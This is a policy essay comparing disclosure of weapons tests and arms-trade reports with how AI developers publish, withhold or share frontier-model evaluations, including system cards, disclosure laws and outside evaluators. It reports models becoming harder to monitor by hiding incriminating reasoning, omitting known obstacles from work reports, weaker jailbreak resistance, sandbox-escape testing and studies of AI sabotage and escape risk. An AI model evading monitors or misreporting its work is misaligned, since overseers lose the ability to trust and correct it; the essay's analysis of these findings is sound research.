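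NATO's *Thorax Injury Risk Assessment of Non-Lethal Projectiles* (2017) sets out how to test a projectile's risk to the chest. The laboratory fires the projectile at a surrogate and records how far and how fast the chest wall moves inwards. At each instant, it multiplies the wall's speed by the compression, which is the depth of the dent divided by the chest's original thickness. The highest product is the score, written (VC)max, and a lower score means the projectile is less likely to break a rib or the breastbone. If a chest 24 centimetres thick has been compressed by 2.4 centimetres while the wall is still moving at 8 metres per second, the product is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 metres per second. Slow squeezes and fast but very shallow blows both score low.

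The scoring draws on experiments at Wayne State University in the United States. Numerical models also need data from real impacts. For a doctoral thesis, Nsiampa built a computer model of the chest, checked it against published experiments and then modelled six projectiles, taking most of their material properties from the literature.

The 2017 edition of the method covered only rib and breastbone fractures from a hit on the breastbone, because there were no studies of the other relevant injuries. A separate NATO test covers skin penetration. According to *NATO Standardized Method for Assessing the Skin Penetration*, researchers validated it with tests on human cadavers.

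NATO members developed these tests to share results. Paulissen (2012), in *NLW effectiveness and standards*, a presentation from the Dutch research organisation TNO, describes a working group that wanted a common frame of reference "to promote the exchange of performance test results". By May 2014, five subgroups, on skin, head, chest, abdomen and accuracy, had submitted two of five planned chapters, according to NDIA's *Non Lethal Capabilities Update* (2014). The chest method followed in 2017, and NATO issued a new edition in 2021. Anyone could buy the 2017 text for €15.75. Its contents list, published by NATO's reseller, includes an appendix recording France's comments and reservations, so the members did not need complete agreement to issue a standard.

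They did not need identical equipment either. *NATO standardized method for assessing the thoracic impact* (2023) explains that a laboratory may use any surrogate whose response to one particular commercial projectile stays within a set range. This is like checking scales with a known weight. The article presents two physical surrogates and one numerical model that are compatible with the method.

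*Development of a Standardized Projectile for KENLW* (Andrei, Robbe and Papy) reports that the reference projectile is fairly expensive and hard to obtain in the United States and Canada, and that testers cannot control its consistency. If batches differ, two laboratories could both pass the check and still get different scores for the same weapon. Andrei and colleagues propose a standard replacement and are comparing three candidates, all at least partly 3D-printed.

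### Why a method is easier to share than a verdict

Each government still decides which weapons to approve. NATO's *Precision Assessment of Non-Lethal Kinetic Energy Weapons and Ammunition* (2021), the companion document on accuracy, makes "no attempt to stipulate acceptance or rejection criteria", except possibly on safety. A country can judge the test results by its own criteria and still compare its measurements with those of other countries.

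Suppose two countries obtain the same chest score for a projectile. One lets riot police fire it from 30 metres, while the other, which tolerates less risk of injury, requires at least 50. They can check each other's measurements without either disclosing or defending its distance limit. A verdict on the weapon is harder to share because it also depends on national law, the weapon's planned use and a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

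A shared test method still reflects choices about which injuries matter. A projectile that scores well on a chest test for broken ribs might still injure the liver, and every laboratory that relied on that test alone would miss the risk.

Non-lethal projectiles are also an easy case, since police forces use them openly and they contain few military secrets. Their history does not show that governments would agree on a public test for a missile's guidance system. It is also unclear how often governments have exchanged results, which was the working group's ultimate aim. The published work shows only that laboratories adopted the method, a necessary step toward that aim.

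### Compulsory reports under the Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2013, regulates the international trade in conventional weapons. Each party must report its arms exports and imports for the previous year by 31 May each year. The reports concern sales rather than the legality of weapons, but they show what governments do when the law requires them to disclose information.

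Parties may leave commercially sensitive or national security information out of their reports, and they may share a whole report only with the treaty's secretariat and the other parties. The table shows the reporting rates that the secretariat published in August 2026 in *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026).

| Year of the transfers | Due reports filed by the next annual conference | Due reports filed by August 2026 | Share of reports closed to the public |
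|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 72% | 87% | 8% |
| 2016 | 63% | 79% | 12% |
| 2017 | 54% | 75% | 15% |
| 2018 | 60% | 78% | 22% |
| 2019 | Not given | 77% | 29% |
| 2020 | 54% | 75% | 35% |
| 2021 | 57% | 73% | 34% |
| 2022 | 58% | 73% | 33% |
| 2023 | 57% | 72% | 30% |
| 2024 | 64% | 69% | 31% |
| 2025 | 61% | 61% | 30% |

Late reports keep arriving, so the rates for recent years will rise. The 61% for 2025 (70 of 115 reports due) is better than the rate at the same stage in most earlier years. But reporting has declined since the first year, and late reports alone don't explain this, since governments have had plenty of time to complete their reports for 2021 and 2022.

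Stohl and Bramlett (2025) found in *Ten Years of ATT Reporting* that 49 of the 53 parties that had filed a required report for 2015 also filed one for 2023. Another 23 parties had never filed a required report by October 2025, and 17 of these were among the world's least developed countries or small island states. Their failure to report probably has more to do with a shortage of staff than a wish for secrecy. Two of the 23, Togo and the Central African Republic, have since filed their first reports.

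The share of reports that are closed rose substantially until 2020 and has since levelled off at around a third. As a result, the public can read a little over 50 reports for 2024, about as many as for 2015, although almost twice as many states had to report.

Few governments have explained why they close their reports. The Stimson Center, an American research institute, and SIPRI surveyed them, and the Stimson Center's *Private ATT Reporting* (2025) lists four explanations:

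- concern about releasing sensitive information
- security
- obligations under another international agreement
- a mistake.

The factsheet does not include the number of states that gave each reason, so readers cannot tell from it whether mistakes were common. Other evidence suggests that secrecy was not always essential. About 95% of the states that have ever closed an annual report have also reported publicly at some time, either under the treaty or to the UN Register of Conventional Arms. Nineteen filed a public report to the Register covering the same year as a treaty report they had closed. Changes in officials or national policy could explain some of this inconsistency.

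A government can also protect one sensitive detail without withholding the whole report. Belgium publicly reported exporting Sidewinder missiles to Ukraine but withheld the number. Australia gave the value of the unmanned combat aircraft it sent there, but not the quantity. Fifteen of the 50 governments that published reports for 2024 said they had left something out.

Public reports can lack useful detail. *Transparency and Reporting* (Control Arms, 2026), a statement by a coalition that campaigns for the Arms Trade Treaty, judged that only 23% of parties had filed a report for 2024 detailed enough to be meaningfully transparent. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026) found that seven of the states that report publicly always combine their small-arms figures, which hides who bought what. Sweden had withheld the number of missiles it exports for decades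 when it first publicly explained why, at a meeting of the treaty's working group on reporting.

### A voluntary register that lost its empty reports

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, set up in 1991 after Iraq invaded Kuwait, covers much of the same trade but relies on voluntary reports, all of which are public. According to UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the latest General Assembly resolution "calls upon" members to take part.

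*The Case for Strengthening Transparency in Conventional Arms Transfers* (Holtom, Mensah and Nicolin, 2022) reports that submissions to the Register fell from 124 for 2001 to about 40 for 2021. Much of the fall came from states that had nothing to declare. "Nil returns", in which a government states that it neither imported nor exported any listed weapons, made up 59% of submissions in 2000–2003 but only 10% by 2020. These percentages imply that nil returns fell from about 70 a year to about four, while reports of actual transfers fell much less. A group of government experts blamed staff shortages, the burden of overlapping reports and the Register's weak connection to many states' security priorities.

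Nil returns distinguish a state with nothing to report from one that is hiding something. Weapons reviews have no equivalent, which is one reason silence about them is hard to interpret.

Participation in the Register has partly recovered. The total for 2021 had risen to 65 states by August 2026, and Nijs's figures for 2025 add up to 72, or 37% of UN members. One likely reason is that parties to the Arms Trade Treaty can now tick a box to let the UN reuse their treaty report. They did so for 41 of the 70 reports for 2025. The largest exporters never stopped taking part, so the Register covers about 90% of the arms trade by volume, according to UNODA.

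Comparing the two systems gives some idea of how much a legal duty increases reporting. For transfers in 2015, 58 states gave the treaty's secretariat information on small arms, while only 23 gave it to the Register. However, small arms are one of the treaty's main categories and were optional in the Register, so the duty may not explain the whole difference. The treaty's lead is also smaller when only public reports are counted. *The end of transparency in international arms transfers?* (2022), an article from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, counted 41 public treaty reports for 2021 and 40 Register submissions.

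### Declarations that few officials read

Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, have exchanged annual declarations since 1987. These cover subjects such as high-security laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. The convention has no inspectors, and review conferences have urged parties to file the declarations but have not made this a treaty obligation.

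More parties are filing declarations. In a meeting transcript published by the United Nations (2025), the head of the convention's support unit said that about 60% of the parties filed declarations for 2024, a record 113. By mid-August 2025, 102 had arrived, 14 more than at the same point a year earlier. The number of parties that had never filed fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 in 2025.

About 65% of the 2025 declarations were open only to other parties to the convention. The public can open a declaration on the convention's website only if the government that filed it has agreed, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions*.

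Yet the officials who can read the closed declarations rarely do. At a workshop in 2024, the support unit polled about 60 of the national officials who handle them. Only 7% said they regularly looked at other countries' declarations, while 59% said they never or hardly ever did. The poll was small and informal, but these officials should be more interested in the declarations than most people. Although the declarations have so few readers, a third of the officials said that preparing their own country's took more than two weeks.

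Shearer, Potter and colleagues' *BWC confidence building measures* also describes the lack of analysis as a weakness, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about accuracy. States have barely changed the forms since 1991. In the UN poll, 77% of the officials who answered saw value in discussing the declarations together. A working group that has been considering confidence-building, among other subjects, met again in August 2026 (CBW Events, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, 2026).

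### What the more successful exchanges had in common

Information is more likely to be useful when the recipient has a decision to make. A government that refuses an export licence can warn other exporters before the same buyer approaches them. Members of the European Union share such refusals with one another, as do members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls. Costa and Holtom say these states trust one another enough to share information in time for licensing decisions. The contrast with the unread biological declarations suggests that this kind of sharing is more useful, but nobody has measured how often a shared refusal changed a decision.

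However, governments cannot always predict who will need the information. Ukraine publicly reported to the Register that it had delivered tanks, artillery and small arms to Kenya in 2007. The next year, pirates seized a ship carrying more weapons on the same route. Journalists and arms specialists established that at least some of the weapons sent to Kenya had gone on to South Sudan. Ukraine's public report made a public debate possible, which a confidential report could not have done.

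A fixed format makes information easier to compare, as the NATO tests show. There is less evidence that it persuades more governments to take part. The share of public reports using the Arms Trade Treaty's current template rose from 53% for 2021 to 80% for 2024, but overall reporting improved only slightly. A form can also allow vague answers. For example, Russia told the Register that it had delivered 12 combat aircraft to Vietnam in 2021, without naming the type. Letting governments use one report for two purposes seems to have increased participation more than standardising the questions did.

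Many governments evidently want the information they share to be protected from onward release, since they keep about a third of their arms trade reports and most of their biological declarations from the public. This is good evidence that they prefer protection, but only moderate evidence that they would not share without it. Nearly all the states that kept an arms trade report from the public have published one at another time. When the Netherlands refuses an export licence, it publishes the destination, the intended user and its reasons, which some other governments share only in confidence. Protection probably matters more for weapons reviews, because their files contain performance data. American lawyers circulate their reviews among colleagues but do not release them to the public.

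The evidence for reciprocity is the weakest. A party can read everyone else's biological declarations and arms trade reports without filing its own, which may encourage some governments not to report. But many of the states that do not report are poor or very small, and limiting access to those that report would not give them the staff to write a report.

States and manufacturers also seem more likely to share information when withholding it has a consequence. The Netherlands will not rely on a foreign government's assessment unless that government supports it with evidence or has earned Dutch trust through experience. Switzerland cannot complete a purchase without confirmation that the weapon is lawful, so a manufacturer that withholds its documents could lose the contract. The Arms Trade Treaty has no comparable penalty for failing to report, and by October 2025 Guinea and Grenada each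 owed ten annual reports. Large exporters had an almost unbroken reporting record, which Holtom and colleagues attribute in many cases to national laws that require them to report. These exporters also have more staff, which may help explain their record.

Helping states to report can sometimes work without penalizing those that don't. Between 2022 and August 2025, the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit trained officials from 145 member states, and the number of members that had never filed a declaration fell sharply over roughly the same period. Other factors may have contributed to the fall, but new penalties were not among them.

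All these judgements depend on exchanges that are publicly known. Treaty secretariats count missing reports, so failures are easy to see. But if an American lawyer sent a Dutch colleague a review and the Dutch then banned the weapon's use near villages, outsiders might never learn of it. Confidential sharing may therefore have worked more often than the public record suggests, and the same problem affects private access to AI evaluations. It is equally possible that states shared very little. Governments could help settle the question by publishing how many of their reviews each year used another state's review or test results, without identifying any weapon.

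## What developers publish about tests of frontier AI models, and what they withhold

Developers of frontier AI models publish far more about their tests than most defence ministries publish about their weapons reviews. Anthropic and OpenAI normally issue a public system card with a new model. The company still chooses the tests, runs most of them and decides what the card includes.

OpenAI and Anthropic each issued two new cards in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. The next version of that model came out on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Everyone can use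 Fable, while organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The cards show how detailed a voluntary disclosure can be, but they are poor evidence of what other developers disclose because they come from only two companies, both large and American.

### What readers learn before they reach a test

OpenAI names the tests it ran on GPT-6 Astra and several it has stopped using, and explains why it dropped them. It also describes part of the procedure. A Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leadership decides, much as the Dutch weapons commission advises a minister.

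OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a policy that sorts dangerous abilities into levels. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given only a general goal. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level.

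Words such as "many" and "hardened" leave room for judgement, as the card shows. In OpenAI's own trials, Astra defeated the protections of a hardened operating system, but Irregular, a security company that also tested the model, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Readers could not have learned of this difference from the rating alone.

OpenAI also publishes unflattering findings. It reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, because the model had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. With GPT-6.2, the company acknowledged that both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work and worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the card, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026)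 credits OpenAI for also admitting that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High level for AI self-improvement. The few weapons reviews with public results contain nothing comparable, since all are approvals.

System cards also have a selection problem, because companies usually publish them with models they have decided to release. A model that did alarmingly badly in testing might never get one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a separate document in which the company argues its case on catastrophic risk claim by claim, includes notes on how it covers unreleased models, which narrows this gap for one developer. The report also has a section on the scope of its redactions.

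Corrections to AI test results are easier to follow than corrections to any national weapons review. OpenAI keeps a dated change log at the top of the Astra card. Less than three weeks after publishing the card, it replaced some health test scores and recorded in the log that a misconfiguration had distorted them. By contrast, outsiders do not know what the Dutch commission changed when it rewrote an opinion in 2015.

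### One test from start to finish

ExploitBench, a public test of hacking ability that OpenAI used on Astra, shows how much a developer can reveal about its methods. It contains 41 security flaws, all already fixed, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into an attack. It receives the vulnerable source code, a short description of the bug, the fix, working copies of the program from before and after the fix, and ordinary debugging tools.

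An automatic grader checks for 16 signs of progress, ranging from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker likes. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and OpenAI counts every sign that appears in at least one of them. Suppose the first attempt shows four signs and the other four attempts add two more. The score for that flaw is 6 ÷ 16, or 37.5%. If any attempt achieves the final goal, the flaw scores 100%. The overall score is the average over all 41 flaws.

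Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested. Because OpenAI published the scoring rule, readers can tell that a model that succeeded only once in five attempts on each flaw would also score 100%. The result therefore shows what Astra can do when given several attempts, but little about how reliably it succeeds.

OpenAI itself doubts the score for a different reason. It warned that the results may be too high because Astra had evidently learned about old V8 flaws in training. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw from 2023 and failed to exploit it, but then recalled another V8 flaw, from 2024, and used that to break in.

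### Four tests compared

The table lists ExploitBench and three other tests. Sandbox Bench is OpenAI's own test of whether a model can break out of the kinds of software meant to contain it. In the protein test, Astra had to predict which of several proteins would bind to a target, an ability that could help people design harmful biological agents as well as medicines. In the exercise for Claude Mythos 5.2, people worked with the model on scientific problems and graders assessed their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results.

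| | ExploitBench (GPT-6 Astra) | Sandbox Bench (GPT-6 Astra) | Protein binding (GPT-6 Astra) | Expert exercise (Claude Mythos 5.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Attack known flaws in a JavaScript engine | Break into unnamed software | Find the one protein in five that binds | Write a report on a bacteriophage or rare-earth scenario |
| Sample size | 41 flaws, five attempts each | 22 challenges | 492 sites on 43 target proteins | 16 participants in each scenario |
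| Prompting and tools | Files and tools listed | Source code and isolated test environments | 3D structures and use of tools | People working with the model |
| Scoring | Complete rule | Recovery of a hidden marker | Percentage, without a full rule | Graders' marks, including feasibility out of 10 |
| Threshold | None for this test alone | None for this test alone | 30% | No clear figure, according to Mowshowitz |
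| Result | 100% | 45.5% (10 of 22) | 0.0% | Best feasibility mark 3 out of 10 |
| Raw data | Public tasks, one attempt described | Names of affected software withheld | Private data set | Summary figures |

The developers disclosed the task, sample size and result in every column, at least in outline. They disclosed thresholds and raw data much less consistently.

The protein test shows why small omissions matter. Each problem had exactly one correct protein among five, but OpenAI did not tell the model how many were correct. Picking one protein at random each time would give a score of about 20%, so a score of exactly zero over hundreds of problems is odd. Astra may often have named several proteins, or none. OpenAI does not explain how it treated such answers, so a reader cannot tell whether the zero reflects poor knowledge of biology or a wrong guess about how many proteins to name.

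OpenAI has since retired the test, partly because of a mistake that no reader of the card could have found. A setting in the test environment had a name containing "single_true", from which some earlier versions of the model inferred that only one protein was correct. OpenAI discovered this when it analysed the models' transcripts. Someone else might have discovered it sooner if the company had published the data or the code.

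Anthropic's exercise is closer to the real danger, because it measures what people can achieve with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Both figures are impressive, but they are judgements rather than timings of people who worked without the model. The feasibility marks were low, and Anthropic found that the model drew on loosely related literature and overestimated how new its ideas were.

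Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not reach its second biology threshold. Mowshowitz agreed, but complained that readers need to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold". If next year's graders estimate 40 working days instead of 15, an outsider will not know whether to expect a different decision.

### Thresholds that readers can check

OpenAI published numerical thresholds for several of its biology tests. It set the threshold for the protein test at 30% after surveying 20 independent experts and consulting its own experts. In another test, Astra had to design DNA sequences that bind strongly to proteins that control genes. The threshold was to beat the designs of Ledidi, a freely available program, 90% of the time. Astra did so in 11.27% of 550 tasks. In a third test, Astra had to predict how viruses that infect bacteria would evolve. Its score was a penalty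 that grows as the model assigns less probability to what happened. The threshold was 9.40 or less, and Astra scored 13.13.

Unlike a bare verdict, such figures show readers how far the model was from the limit and let them dispute the limit. A virologist might argue, for instance, that an evolutionary prediction with a penalty of 11 would already be useful to someone planning an attack.

However, the thresholds do not bind OpenAI, which calls them "indicative" and announced in the same card that it was retiring two of these three tests. A developer could abuse this freedom by dropping a test whenever a model came close to failing it. That is unlikely here, because Astra was far from both limits and OpenAI gave a technical reason for retiring each test. The DNA test, for example, used another computer model to judge the answers, so a high score might only have meant that Astra had learned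 to reproduce that model's mistakes.

Other published judgements left out the threshold figure. OpenAI gave Astra 41 real bugs from its own research experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. OpenAI said this was below its indicative threshold for the High level but did not state the threshold alongside the score. When GPT-6.2 Astra reached the High level for self-improvement two months later, readers of the earlier passage could not judge how close its predecessor had come.

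Some tests are so new that developers have not set a threshold for concern. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a simulated laboratory in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from its own mistakes over several simulated weeks of work. OpenAI wrote that it did not yet know what result should cause concern. Admitting this is more useful than keeping quiet about the test, but without a threshold, no result could have counted against the release.

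### Tests that a model may already have seen

Developers have a good technical reason to keep test questions private. They train language models on huge amounts of text, which can include published tests and discussions of them, so a model may have already learned the answers. Specialists call this contamination, and Astra's use of a remembered flaw in ExploitBench is a clear example. Weapons reviewers do not have this reason for secrecy, because a missile performs the same whether or not its designers have read the test plan.

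OpenAI dealt with the problem by building a second version of ExploitBench from flaws that became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor and found two flaws that nobody had reported, so memorization alone does not explain its high score on the public test. OpenAI also used SRE-Bench, in which a model has to work out how a program functions without seeing its source code. The benchmark's 262 programs derive from 19 that its makers wrote privately, so they should not have been in any model's training data. Astra solved 99.2% of them in at least one of four tries.

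The risk of contamination justifies withholding questions and answers, but a model would not score higher for having read that a test contains 262 programs, that graders require six objectives for a full solution, or that the threshold is 30%. Once OpenAI has retired a test, contamination can no longer spoil it, and the company could publish the questions so that others can check the old results. The protein data might still have to stay private because they are proprietary.

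Keeping test questions private does not stop a developer from training its model towards them. A company that holds the questions and trains the model can do this deliberately, or unintentionally by repeatedly adjusting whatever scores badly. Outsiders can only trust the company to keep testing and training separate. OpenAI addressed this in its jailbreak tests by taking half the prompts from an automated attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Publishing that fact helps, but real assurance would require someone outside the company to hold the questions.

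Keeping a test private also makes it harder for other people to correct it. While using SEC-Bench Pro, a public test that uses 183 flaws in browser software, OpenAI found that the automatic grader often could not identify the true cause of a flaw. It built a better grader and reported the improvement to the test's maintainer, who can pass it on to every other developer. Only OpenAI or someone it had let in could have found the misleading setting in the private protein test.

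### Details that could help an attacker

The security argument for withholding details is familiar from weapons reviews, and it is unusually easy to check in cybersecurity. In one trial, OpenAI told Astra to break into a widely used browser. OpenAI's experts could supervise but not offer ideas, and Astra could share the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections, and 12 hours later it had adapted the attack to the official release. OpenAI published the times, the tools and the outcome, but not the browser's name or how the attack worked.

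Anyone who learned those details could have used them against people who had not yet updated their browsers. The same concern applies to Sandbox Bench, since all but one of the flaws in it were unknown to the software's makers. OpenAI said it was reporting the flaws to the companies and projects concerned.

Software makers can usually repair a flaw within weeks or months, so this reason for secrecy is short-lived. OpenAI could later publish the product names and the attack, and outside experts could then judge whether the browser was as well defended as the card implied. A defence ministry has to wait much longer, because an army may keep a missile in service for thirty years.

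Biological threats cannot be patched in this way. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to try to extract dangerous ideas from a version of the model without its usual safeguards, using short, open-ended prompts. They worked in a secure environment and shared no details outside the testing group. Turner quotes OpenAI as explaining that publishing specific findings could itself be a risk, because it would draw attention to harmful insights. OpenAI published only the experts' general verdict that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation".

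The explanation gives a convincing reason to withhold the ideas themselves, but not other details a reader would want, such as how many hours the experts spent, how many prompts they tried and what they would have regarded as a strong performance. None of those details would help anyone make a weapon. The announcement resembles the British minister's statement on the Charm-3 tank round, but OpenAI at least attributed the verdict to people whose reputations do not depend on selling the model.

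OpenAI takes a similar approach to its safeguards. The card summarises an internal Safeguards Report but omits details that attackers could use. OpenAI also wrote three scenarios to test its defences against biological weapons, each with a different pathogen and kind of attacker. It withholds these from the public but showed them to selected outsiders for comment.

### The cryptography announcement

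The most extreme case so far came on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement on cryptography. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the algorithms that protect the internet. They informed the United States government before issuing the statement, which did not name the algorithms or disclose the companies' own methods.

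On the six levels of disclosure, the companies revealed that the finding exists and roughly how serious it is. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies also said they would complete their own switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Naming the affected algorithms would have shown attackers where to look, and even a vague announcement reveals that a weakness exists. Unlike a flaw in a browser, a weakness in a widely used algorithm can take years to remove, because banks, governments and manufacturers all have to replace the algorithm in their own systems. The case for secrecy is therefore as strong as it is for any missile still in service.

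The companies nevertheless identified standards that remain safe. This gave engineers a reason to act and showed them which standards to move to, without telling attackers what to target.

The public cannot assess the claim because the statement leaves out how much computing power an attack would need and how the companies decided that the threat was not immediate. Both companies also benefit if people believe their unreleased models are extraordinarily capable. This is a reason for someone without that interest to see the evidence, though it does not suggest that the finding is wrong.

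### Commercial value and other people's secrets

Developers compete with one another, and a good test is worth money because it shows researchers which changes improve a model. A rival with the same test could improve its own models faster. Some tests would also reveal details of the developer's own work. One OpenAI test measures how well a model writes efficient code for the company's own chips, and the 41 research bugs come from experiments that OpenAI has good reason to keep from competitors.

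As with the manufacturers' data in weapons reviews, this justifies keeping the material private but gives little reason to withhold the result. OpenAI seems to accept the distinction, since it describes both tests and reports how Astra did on them.

Developers sometimes withhold test material that belongs to a third party. Turner describes Bio-Probe, an OpenAI test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. It uses 21 results from experiments that seven academics carried out in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet made public. The academics presumably want to publish first. Once they do, the results no longer need to be kept secret, but the test loses its value because the next model may have been trained on their papers.

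Commercial interest may also explain some of the openness. OpenAI's customers want to know that Astra can find flaws in their software, so publishing a perfect score on a hacking test is good advertising as well as a warning. OpenAI deserves most credit for disclosing results that no customer would welcome, such as the model's greater ability to evade monitoring.

### Indices and reporting standards

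Differences in method make cards hard to compare. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with its new scores, because its policies, graders and data have changed. Since the previous card, it had even adjusted the scoring of ExploitBench, a public test, which raised the results slightly. Methods differ more between companies, so the protein test and the expert exercise don't show whether Astra or Mythos is more dangerous.

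A common reporting format would help. McCaslin and colleagues proposed one, STREAM, in 2025 after consulting 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. It lists what developers should report about chemical and biological tests of their models so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. Like NATO's method for testing non-lethal projectiles, it leaves the decision about acceptable risk to others. Outside evaluators have begun to adopt standards too. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) links to a full account of its methods, which includes a check against AEF-1, a standard for independent assessments.

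The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their data, computing power, models and users. In the 2025 edition the average fell to 40, from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies, so the fall is partly due to a tougher assessment. Because the index covers much more than safety tests, a company could publish an excellent account of its biology tests and still score badly if it disclosed nothing about its training data.

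Neither approach shows whether the disclosures are true. An index can give a company credit for stating its sample size, but it can't detect when the name of a setting gives away a test's answer.

### What developers must publish and what they must only file

Until recently, developers published system cards either voluntarily or because they had promised to. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some disclosure, and they distinguish between what the public may see and what only an authority receives.

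The European Union's AI Act mainly requires disclosure to regulators rather than to the public. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, document the methods and results, and give the documents to the EU's AI Office on request. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, spells out the details. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each model. They publish a summary only as far as is needed to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

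California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires more public disclosure. Large developers must publish the framework they use to assess catastrophic risks, including their thresholds. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use of their models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, but the law exempts these from public records requests. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

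SB 53 requires developers to publish their criteria and a summary of their findings, but largely lets them decide whether to publish their test methods and evidence. The detailed account of ExploitBench goes well beyond a summary, so a company could comply with a much shorter card.

The redaction rule is stricter than anything that applies to weapons reviews. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns allow. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. A Californian developer that cited two reasons without saying which applied, as the British defence ministry did over its drone statistics, would struggle to show that it had justified the removal.

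New York's RAISE Act initially went further. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to record their tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them, though not to publish those records. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, with a starting date of 1 January 2027. Developers could have kept such records without revealing any secrets, and the records would have allowed later checks even of tests like the one on protein binding, whose flaw came to light only because OpenAI had kept the transcripts and gone back to read them.

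## Confidential access to model evaluations for outside evaluators and governments

Anyone can read a system card, including competitors and criminals. Developers can instead show sensitive material to an outside evaluator, a person or body outside the developer that tests a model or checks the developer's tests. The evaluator studies the material under an agreement and then publishes a conclusion. Readers still don't see all the evidence, but they get an assessment from someone other than the developer.

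Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives outside evaluators confidential access. Some of its safety information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of training and computing power. Anthropic wants evaluators to understand its systems about as well as it does, and to tell the public what they conclude about the risks.

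The best-documented evaluator is METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It is funded by donations and has run trial risk assessments with Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI.

### What METR sees and who controls publication

The terms of access vary by project. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions.

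Three other projects from 2026 show how much the terms can vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk of AI agents working inside four companies escaping those companies' control. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR that October, examined Anthropic's safety argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

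| Project | What METR saw | Company's power over the text | What the company removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, February–March | Non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | No right to approve the final report | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report says so |
| Safety argument, October | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Veto over publication; could redact any part | Nothing |
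| Research speed, November | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic could have blocked the October review but removed nothing from it, while under the November terms it removed a great deal. This is probably because the October reviewers had read only one document, much of it already public, whereas the November team had spent eleven weeks with figures that competitors would like to have. A company's formal power over a text therefore doesn't reliably predict how much it will cut. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence for their conclusions, but they may be able to publish less of it.

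Anthropic has since formalised the deeper kind of access. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, now have company hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

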